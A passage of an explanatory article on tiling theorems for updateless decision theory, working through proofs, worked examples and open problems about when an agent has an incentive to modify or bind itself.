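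if E(u | π\* = π) ≥ E(u | π\* = P), then E(u | π\*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π\*(o) = P(o)) for every observation o

The proof requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's current policy, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. This condition fails in the two-button problem, where pressing green twice is the best policy but pressing green once can look worse than pressing red.

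**Theorem 2.** If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never ranks a self-modifying action above every action that isn't self-modifying.

The proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some observation o, UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every action that isn't self-modifying. Then P(o) is self-modifying, and it is worth more than any action at o that isn't.
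2. P and eff(P) have the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
3. Since eff(P) is at least as good as P overall, Policy Coordination implies that the action eff(P) prescribes at o is worth at least as much as P(o).
4. But eff(P) contains no self-modifying actions, which contradicts step 1.

The proof depends almost entirely on the Policy Coordination assumption. Step 3 applies it to a single policy, the agent's own policy with the modifications removed. This immediately gives the theorem's conclusion, that the agent has an action at least as good as modifying itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable. They assume that the agent approves of its own decisions, so its trust in itself doesn't come from considering how it makes them.

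### Trusting a choice the agent cannot foresee

Their third theorem drops Policy Coordination and assumes instead that the agent has some knowledge of its own decision rule. Suppose a modification m, with look-alike m̂, is available at observation o and forces the action f at another observation, o′. In the mugging, o is the moment before the toss, m is the agent binding itself to pay, o′ is being asked to pay after heads, and f is paying.

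The proof compares two kinds of value, both calculated from the prior. V(a) is the value of taking action a at o. V(a, b) is the value of taking a at o and b at o′.

V(a) = E(u | π\*(o) = a)

V(a, b) = E(u | π\*(o) = a and π\*(o′) = b)

Below, a stands for any action at o that isn't self-modifying, and b stands for any action at o′. The agent also needs two ways of describing its response to o′ without naming it:

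- J is whichever action at o′ belongs to the best pair. It is the b that makes the maximum of V(a, b) over a as large as possible.
- S is whichever action at o′ looks best when considered by itself. It is the b with the highest E(u | π\*(o′) = b), which is the action UDT 1.0 chooses there.

The agent can suppose that its response to o′ will be J without having worked out whether J is paying or refusing, just as you can decide to buy the cheapest ticket before you know which airline sells it. V(a, J) is the value of taking a at o, given that supposition.

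Demski and colleagues make five assumptions, which apply to every modification and every pair of different observations.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification forces exactly one action, at a different observation, and the forced action is not itself self-modifying. | mod(m) = {(o′, f)}, where o′ ≠ o and f is not self-modifying |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Making the modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and taking the forced action anyway. | V(m) = V(m̂, f) |
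| Faith in Joint Argmax | Supposing that the response to o′ will be "whichever action belongs to the best pair" is worth at least as much as the best pair. | max over a of V(a, J) ≥ max over a and b of V(a, b) |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the action that looks best by itself at o′ also belongs to the best pair. | p(S = J) = 1 |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that at o′ it will take whichever action looks best by itself. | p(π\*(o′) = S) = 1 |

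**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

The proof shows that the modification is worth no more than the best action that isn't self-modifying. It starts from the value of the modification and reaches the value of that action through steps that never decrease the value.

| Line | Value | Why it is at least as large as the line above |
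|---|---|---|
| 1 | V(m) | |
| 2 | V(m̂, f) | Equal, by Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 3 | max over a of V(a, f) | m̂ is one of the actions a |
| 4 | max over a and b of V(a, b) | f is one of the actions b |
| 5 | max over a of V(a, J) | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 6 | max over a of V(a, S) | Equal, by Action Coordination |
| 7 | max over a of V(a) | Equal, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

Line 2 separates the modification into an action at o and an action at o′, which is possible because Limited Self-Modification guarantees that m forces only the action at o′. In line 3, the agent may do something better at o than pretending, and in line 4, it may also do something better at o′ than the forced action. Neither step needs a further assumption about the agent, because adding options can't lower a maximum.

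Line 4 is the value of the best pair of actions, but UDT 1.0 can only choose its action at o and leave its response to o′ for later. The last three lines show that it loses nothing by doing so. Line 5 replaces the named action at o′ with the supposition that the agent will take the action from the best pair. Line 6 replaces that description with "whichever action looks best by itself", which the agent is certain picks out the same action. Line 7 drops the supposition, because the agent was already certain that it would act this way, and supposing something you are certain of doesn't change an expectation.

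Together, the lines give V(m) ≤ max over a of V(a). So some action that isn't self-modifying is at least as good as m. This holds for any modification m, which proves the theorem.

An agent that hasn't finished thinking can violate line 5. Suppose an agent facing the mugging knows that waiting and then paying is worth $45, and that waiting and then refusing is worth nothing. It hasn't yet compared the two, and it assigns only 0.7 probability to J being "pay". It then values waiting and relying on J at 0.7 × $45 = $31.50. If it meets the other assumptions, it values waiting at $31.50 and binding at $45, so it has a $13.50 incentive to bind itself. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* points out, any shortfall at this step carries through to the conclusion without growing, so the incentive can't exceed it.

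Theorem 3 comes closer to meeting the Vingean principle than the other two, because the agent doesn't have to know which action it will take at o′. It concludes that the later choice needs no correction just from knowing that it will use the UDT 1.0 rule to make it.

An appendix to *Understanding Trust* proves an earlier variant with a stronger conclusion, that a modification is never better than its look-alike. The variant requires a stricter form of Action Coordination, which excludes more problems. Under this form, learning how the agent responds to one observation never changes its best response to another. In the two-button problem, an agent that is confident it will press green at the other request can satisfy the ordinary form but not the stricter one, because learning that it had pressed red there would make red its best response. Demski and colleagues consider the version with the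 weaker requirement an improvement.

### What binding is worth to each kind of agent

As calculated earlier, an agent that updates has a $45 incentive to bind itself before Omega's scan, because it expects to refuse to pay otherwise. An agent that follows UDT 1.0 or UDT 1.1 expects to pay even if it isn't bound, so it values binding itself and remaining unbound at $45 each.

| Agent | Value of binding | Value of waiting | Gain from binding |
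|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | $45 | $0 | $45 |
| UDT | $45 | $45 | $0 |

The proof of Theorem 3 shows where the two agents differ. Every line of the chain is worth $45 for UDT. Lines 1 to 6 are also worth $45 for the updating agent, since paying is the best response to Omega's request by the prior, but line 7 is worth $0. The updating agent will have stopped using the prior by the time Omega asks, so it won't take the action that the prior favors. It may know its own decision procedure perfectly, but that procedure isn't the one the theorem describes.

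In the two-button problem, UDT 1.0 can fail one step earlier, at line 6, because the button that looks best by itself isn't the one in the best pair.

All three theorems rule out a *strict* preference for modification, but none shows that the agent strictly prefers to stay as it is. In the mugging, UDT is indifferent between binding itself and waiting if both are free, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it takes the first option on its list and binding comes first, it binds itself. If binding costs $2, waiting is better by $2, so UDT does not bind itself.

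Indifference doesn't mean UDT would accept every change. Binding itself to *refuse* is worth $0, the same as pretending to bind itself and then refusing, so UDT prefers waiting by $45. Unlike the "ignorant" agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, UDT can tell this harmful modification from a harmless one.

But a UDT agent can be indifferent to a change that matters to other people. If the mugging is the only problem it expects to face, it sees no loss in replacing itself with a simple program that pays whenever Omega asks. The program would do what the agent had planned to do in the mugging, but it wouldn't follow UDT and might do badly in a problem the agent hadn't expected. The agent can also be indifferent to changes in what it would do after an event to which its prior gives no probability. Suppose it is certain that the coin can't land on its edge, and that nobody's payments depend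 on what it would do if that happened. Then, by its prior, a modification that made it hand over all its money if the coin landed on its edge wouldn't lower its expected utility.

A designer could deal with this by adding a tie-breaking rule that stops the agent from modifying itself when another option is equally good. Such an option exists whenever the theorems' assumptions hold, so an agent with this rule would then never choose to modify itself.

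## How to check the assumptions behind the proof

Theorem 3 shows that an agent following UDT 1.0 has no incentive to modify itself if five assumptions hold. An agent that violates one of them may still prefer not to modify itself. You can check by constructing a problem in which the assumption fails, then comparing the value of the modification with the value of the best action that doesn't modify the agent.

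### Fairness, and correlations that change over time

Fine-Grained Fairness assumes that modifying itself is worth the same to an agent as pretending to do so and then taking the action the modification would have forced. A $1 bonus for genuine rewrites breaks this assumption, but the assumption can also fail when nobody cares how the agent thinks.

A reader of Demski's 2024 essay on open-minded UDT argued that UDT probably doesn't tile, because an agent's decision to modify itself now may be correlated with different things than its later choice is. Lukas Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes the problem behind this argument.

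Alice and Bob each launch a program to act for them. The two programs then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. One program on offer is a "defect-bot" that never pays. The other follows UDT and treats its own choice as evidence about what similar programs do. Neither side can observe or predict anything about the other. Alice holds three beliefs:

- Bob is equally likely to launch either program.
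- If both sides launch UDT programs, the two will almost certainly act alike.
- Her choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob launches or what it does.

If Alice launches the UDT program, it will calculate that paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. Refusing is worth $0, because a UDT program on Bob's side would then refuse too, so Alice's program will pay. Alice can foresee this, and she expects Bob's program to pay if it follows UDT. In her view, she has a 50% chance of receiving $10 whichever program she launches, so the only effect of launching the UDT program is to cost her $1.

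| Who is judging | Value of paying | Value of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| The UDT program, during the game | $4 | $0 |
| Alice, before the launch | $4 | $5 |

Alice launches the defect-bot. If Bob reasons the same way, both get nothing, whereas two UDT programs would have earned them $9 each.

Finnveden's Alice uses ordinary EDT, but she has observed nothing yet, so an updateless Alice with the same beliefs would reach the same answer. We can therefore treat Alice and her program as one UDT agent at two moments. Before the game, binding itself to refuse is worth $5 to the agent. Pretending to bind itself and then refusing is worth $0, because a free refusal is evidence that Bob's program refuses too. Fine-Grained Fairness requires these two values to be equal, so the assumption fails here. Leaving itself free is worth $4, so the agent has a $1 incentive to bind itself.

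Finnveden suspects that an evidential agent generally wants its successor to benefit whoever the agent itself was correlated with when it chose the successor. The moment of choosing then works like the cut-off in Son-of-CDT. The agent would also want its successor to look for evidence about those old correlations. For example, suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a cheap test is equally likely to come out positive or negative. Alice's paying raises the probability that Bob pays by 0.5 if the test is positive, but by only 0.1 if it is negative. A policy of always paying is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × $3 − $1) = −$0.10. If both sides run the test, paying only when it is positive is worth $0.25, less the cost of the test.

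The successor can't use every kind of evidence this way. If it counted Alice's own decision as evidence, that decision would be a fixed fact that nobody else's choice could seem to influence, and the successor would conclude that it had no reason to benefit anyone. Finnveden also assumes throughout that the agents can't see or predict one another. He says that if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had launched, the UDT program would be much better than the defect-bot.

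#### Does a rule tile, or when does it tile?

Demski replied that tiling arguments always depend on assumptions, so the question is under which conditions a rule tiles. He would exclude Alice's case by assuming that a later action has the same correlations as an earlier modification that forces it. He regards this as part of fairness, because the two differ only in how the agent arrives at the same policy.

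The reader agreed that this would defeat the counterexample but called it a big assumption. Suppose a person decides whether to program an AI system to take some action, and a thousand years later the system, now a superintelligence with a computer the size of Jupiter, decides for itself whether to take it. The reader guessed that the person's decision would correlate mostly with the decisions of other humans and other evolved species, while the system's decision would correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences.

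Demski is right that the example doesn't contradict the theorem, since it violates the stated fairness assumption. The usual argument for that assumption is that we can reasonably set aside worlds that punish agents for how they are built, such as for being written in C++. That argument doesn't cover this example, because nobody punishes Alice for how she thinks, or even observes it. Fairness fails here because of what she believes about the link between her choice and Bob's, so anyone applying the theorem has to check the agent's beliefs about such links as well as the payoffs.

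The exact equality in the assumption is stricter than Alice's problem requires. Let d be the amount by which launching the UDT program, rather than the defect-bot, raises the probability that Bob's program pays. Alice gains $10 × d − $1 by launching the UDT program, so she launches it if d is above 0.1. The program's own choice during the game changes that probability by 0.5. Alice would still launch the UDT program if her choice had only a quarter of that influence, because d would then be 0.125.

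Demski hopes for something similar in general. He treats such assumptions as sanity checks on a decision theory, and would count it as a success if UDT chose its successors reasonably even when the assumptions fail. He also thinks UDT may need to be generalized. The reader wanted a defence of the idea that the correlations typically match in practice, but Demski's reply didn't offer one.

### Edits that change more than one choice

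Limited Self-Modification allows a modification to force exactly one action, at a different observation, and the modification always works. Real programs don't fit this description well, because a single line of code can affect thousands of later choices.

Extending the two-button problem to three numbered requests shows why the limit matters. The agent gets $10 if it presses green all three times, $5 if it presses red all three times, and nothing otherwise. At each request, an agent following UDT 1.0 expects to press red at the other two, whichever button it presses now.

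| Action at the first request | Later presses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Press red | Red, red | $5 |
| Press green and force green at one later request | One green, one red | $0 |
| Press green and force green at both later requests | Green, green | $10 |

If each available edit can force only one press, the agent doesn't modify itself and earns $5. The other four assumptions can all still hold. Action Coordination compares only two requests at a time, and as long as the agent expects to press red at the third, pressing red is best for any pair. If an edit can force both later presses, the agent has a $5 incentive to modify itself. So a theorem that allowed larger edits would need a stronger coordination assumption that covers groups of choices instead of pairs.

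Demski and colleagues call their restrictions on self-modification severe. They expect that researchers can weaken this restriction significantly, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. A permanent modification can change infinitely many later choices, so the agent will never have seen all the consequences.

Demski addressed the requirement of certainty in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), where the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. For a robot, soldering its own circuits and climbing a wet ladder then carry the same kind of risk to different degrees. If an action earns $20 but has a 5% chance of ruining a later choice worth $100, the agent should value it at $15. This describes a physical machine better, since such a machine can damage itself accidentally. Demski calls the paper an incremental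 improvement.

### Whether the agent's choices fit together, and whether it knows its own rule

Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure both require the agent to be certain of something. Action Coordination can fail in the two-button problem, and that failure gives the agent its $5 incentive to force the second press.

An agent that suspects it has a fault can violate Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Suppose that, in the $10 and $100 version of counterfactual mugging, the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a bug will make it refuse when Omega asks for the money. Omega predicts what the agent will do, bug included, so waiting is worth 0.9 × $45 = $40.50. Binding itself is worth $45, so the agent has a $4.50 incentive to do so. This seems right, since an agent with good reason to doubt its later conduct ought to guard against it.

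Even an agent without a bug may have trouble representing this knowledge. To suppose that it will take "whichever action looks best", the agent needs beliefs about its own expected values, which it calculates from the same probabilities it uses to reason about them. Demski and colleagues count this reliance on self-reference as a weakness of their proof. Paul Christiano and others proposed a system in 2013 that handles such reasoning without contradiction, but no computer could feasibly run it.

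### Knowing how good a choice will be before making it

Under Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can be unsure which action it will take later, but it must not underestimate that action's value. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

A chess program with a time limit can predict that it will play the best move it finds, but not whether that move will win, because finding out could take far more computation than it has. An agent that always knew the exact value of its best option would only have to check its options until it found one with that value. The assumption therefore comes close to giving the agent unlimited computation, and Demski and colleagues say that it almost violates the Vingean principle. Their agent estimates the value of its later action as accurately as if it foresaw that action, even though it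 doesn't.

An agent that undervalues its later choice has a reason to bind itself, as in the earlier $13.50 example. Overestimates don't violate the assumption. Suppose the best pair of actions is worth $45, but the agent overrates its later judgement and expects $60. It will see no reason to bind itself and will turn down the offer, even if it will later choose badly. Theorem 3 still holds for this agent, although its trust in itself is mistaken.

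### Prices for statements that nobody has proved

To replace Faith in Joint Argmax with a realistic assumption, researchers need a model of an agent whose beliefs improve as it thinks. Demski and colleagues start from *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016.

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if you don't, a bookmaker could offer you a set of bets that you would accept and that would lose you money whatever happened. The argument assumes that the bookmaker knows only what you know, but this bookmaker can also work out every logical consequence of that knowledge. Losing a bet about the trillionth digit of pi to someone who has calculated it doesn't make you irrational.

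Logical induction requires only that an agent's beliefs be hard to exploit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, describes a logical inductor as setting daily prices for statements of arithmetic, as if each were a stock, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. By definition, no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profits by trading these stocks.

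For example, suppose the inductor indefinitely priced statements like "this digit of pi is even" at 0.60, but only half of them turned out to be true. A trader could sell one share in each statement for $0.60 and pay out $1 on half of them, for an average profit of $0.10 per sale. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep mispricing the statements this way.

This condition restricts the inductor only in the long run. Its early prices can be almost anything, so they make a poor prior for an updateless agent.

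### A restricted result for logical inductors

Researchers have proved one tiling result for an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate utility. At each turn, the agent takes action 0 or action 1, whichever it expects to be better. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of actions, but early actions matter most, so a long enough initial sequence determines the utility to within any given margin. The proof rescales the utilities at each turn because otherwise the gain from any change would shrink to zero simply because later actions matter less.

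Suppose the agent considers letting another program choose its next k actions, where k is fixed. The proof shows that, in the long run, the agent's expected gain from doing so falls to zero or below. It first shows that the agent comes to trust its own choice for one step, then uses that to show trust for two steps, and so on up to k.

The main assumption resembles Faith in Joint Argmax. In the long run, the agent must expect as much utility from "whatever action I take" as from the specific action it rates highest, even if another program chose a limited number of its past actions. An environment can break the assumption by predicting the agent and penalising only the action it takes. The agent then learns to expect 0 from whatever it does but 1/2 from each specific action, because it can't tell in advance which one the environment will penalise. If the environment keeps penalising what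 the original program would have done, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

Other restrictions make the result narrower than it sounds:

- The other program's actions must be quick to compute in advance, and can't depend on the agent's own prices. The result therefore avoids the main difficulty raised by the Vingean principle.
- The utility function takes the actions as a direct input, so no prediction can vary with the agent's choice. An agent like this learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The result therefore leaves out the cases in which updatelessness matters.
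- The traders need a record of the agent's past actions. If the agent will forget some of them, its future opinions may not be a reliable guide to what it should do now.
- The number k can't grow with time.

The example of a swimmer illustrates the last restriction. She could reach a distant island if she kept swimming, but the island keeps moving away. She may stay on the shore because she isn't sure she would keep going at every stage. If she is 99% sure of herself at each of 100 stages, and treats the stages as independent, she can be only about 37% sure of completing them all. A proof that builds trust one step at a time has the same problem when the number of steps keeps increasing.

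### What counts as an observation when an agent thinks

An agent's beliefs change when it thinks, even if it observes nothing new. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), Demski showed how this can make an agent inconsistent.

Sandy and Omega bet on digits of pi that neither can yet predict. Omega offers Sandy good odds, but it can't force her to pay if she loses, so it bets only if it predicts that she will pay. If she has equal chances of winning $12 and losing $10, a policy of paying her losses is worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $10 = $1 per bet.

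Sandy is updateless about coin flips and would pay if she lost a bet on one. But she recalculates her updateless decision whenever she learns more mathematics. If the bet were on a mathematical digit, and someone computed the digit and showed that she had lost, she could rule out the case in which she won. Paying would then look like a pure loss, so she would refuse. Omega foresees this and never offers her the bet, so she would gain by modifying herself to pay.

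Sandy could avoid the problem by freezing her mathematical beliefs, but then she would never benefit from anything she later worked out. In a 2015 post, Demski suggested treating the results of her thinking like observations. She would model each check for contradictions as a random event and choose a policy that bases her actions on both her observations and the results of her checks. Her policy could then include "pay if I find that I lost". To score that policy, she has to give some probability to mathematically impossible worlds, such as one in which the digit of pi is different. Demski argued for the approach informally, without writing out the formulas.

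In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues replace the observation with a complete list of the agent's beliefs, so a policy is a function from belief states to actions. An updateless agent needs a probability for every observation it might make, but at any moment a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement listing all of those probabilities would be far longer than any of the statements themselves, so the inductor has no meaningful probability for "tomorrow my beliefs will be these".

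Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution in unpublished work, which he calls *Bayesian Logical Induction*. It leaves the prices of "small" statements alone, apart from rounding them, and sets the prices of "large" statements, including those that describe a whole price list. For any statement φ, these prices must satisfy

today's price of φ = Σ (probability that tomorrow's list is L) × (price of φ in L)

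where the sum runs over the possible lists. Suppose "the trillionth digit of pi is even" costs 0.5 today, and the only possible lists for tomorrow price it at 0.9 or 0.3. The agent has to give the first list a probability of 1/3, because 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. When it sees tomorrow's list, its new price for the statement is simply its old price conditional on that list. The agent can therefore treat a change of mind as an observation in the ordinary sense.

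The equation can hold even when the agent's expectations about its own beliefs aren't sensible. For example, an agent that is certain its prices will never change satisfies the equation. That agent gives any change a probability of zero, and an updateless agent has no basis for choosing a response to an event it gave zero probability.

A UDT agent also needs to judge what would follow if its policy gave a particular action in a particular belief state. Demski and colleagues suggest two further conditions. The first is that the agent's estimates of quantities should add up, so that its estimate for A + B is the sum of its estimates for A and B. The second, proposed by Martín Soto, is that the agent should believe a general rule's instances to the extent that it believes the rule, even when an instance is a very long statement. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions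 would let UDT 1.0 tile with limited computation, but they have no proof. In 2023, Demski and Soto specified a form of UDT based on logical induction, but it did not lead to a tiling theorem, and *Understanding Trust* describes it as not a very good form of UDT.

### An incentive that disappears on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an attempt at such a theorem. The manuscript has no author's name or date, but it cites work from September 2025. It appears on the website of a doctoral student in mathematics who gives only the name Ed. It is unreviewed, so its claims are provisional.

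The agent faces the same decision over and over, and learns the value of each pair of actions from experience. Various hypotheses recommend a pair and promise a reward, and the agent stops relying on hypotheses that keep delivering less than they promise. (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published this model of learning in 2023.) Let V_t(a) be the agent's estimate in round t of the value of action a. The main theorem is that, for any self-modifying action m,

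(1/T) × Σ [V_t(m) − max over a of V_t(a)]⁺ → 0 as T grows

where the sum runs over the first T rounds, a stands for any action that isn't self-modifying, and [x]⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The agent's average incentive to modify itself therefore shrinks to nothing.

The average incentive per round can approach zero while the agent continues to have incentives to modify itself. Suppose it has a $13.50 incentive in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and none in other rounds. It has 100 such incentives in the first 10,000 rounds, for an average of 13.5 cents, and 1,000 in the first million, for an average of 1.35 cents. The theorem allows this pattern, although the agent has an incentive to modify itself infinitely often. If the modification is permanent, acting on the incentive once changes the agent for all later rounds.

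The manuscript also covers small doubts about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Each corresponds to a step in the proof that replaces one supposition with another. To find the most that such a doubt can add to the incentive, you add the agent's probabilities that the assumption fails under each supposition, then multiply the sum by the range of possible utilities. Payoffs in the mugging run from −$10 to $100, a range of $110, so two probabilities of 2% add at most 0.04 × $110 = $4.40.

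The doubts fade on average only if the agent's estimates also match the rewards it receives in the long run and its probabilities for the events that affect its decisions are accurate on average. It can be wrong about other statements. The basic version of the theorem also requires that one action be better than the alternatives whatever the agent does at the other observation, and that the agent's choice at one observation be no evidence about its choice at the other.

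An example from the manuscript shows why the last condition matters. The utilities are as follows.

| Action here | If the other choice is X | If the other choice is Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But suppose an agent that takes A here will choose Y at the other observation, and one that takes B will choose X. Then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8, so an agent using UDT 1.0 takes B, and the proof fails. Together, the two conditions exclude the two-button problem and any other problem in which the best choice at one observation depends on the choice at another. An agent using UDT 1.0 is most likely to have an incentive to rewrite itself in those problems.

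The manuscript describes two ways to drop the assumption that the choices are independent. One requires the action the agent actually takes to be the best response to every possible choice at the other observation. The agent can verify this condition itself, but it may settle on a policy that isn't the best one overall.

The other way is for the agent to commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. Neither condition on the utility table is then necessary. The agent can learn the value of irreversible modifications without carrying them out, because fairness lets it try the look-alike together with the forced action.

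An earlier attempt at a proof, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, had trouble with exploration. Its argument assumed that the agent always chooses the option it rates highest, but an exploring agent sometimes chooses another. The argument also needed well-defined expectations for the options the agent turns down, which is a problem if the agent is certain never to take them. In *Tiling Without Omniscience*, exploration is harmless because it takes up a vanishing share of the rounds and so adds nothing to the average.

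As the manuscript acknowledges, exploration doesn't help an agent that faces a decision only once. Exploration is also unsafe in a world with deadly traps. The theorem also assumes fairness, so an agent in Alice's position could keep wanting to bind itself in every round.

The manuscript also keeps Limited Self-Modification, and its proof assumes that the modified agent still uses the same prices. A successor with its own logical inductor would have different prices, and the manuscript leaves that case open. The dam controller that wants to build a faster successor faces this open case, because the successor will have worked out things the controller hasn't.
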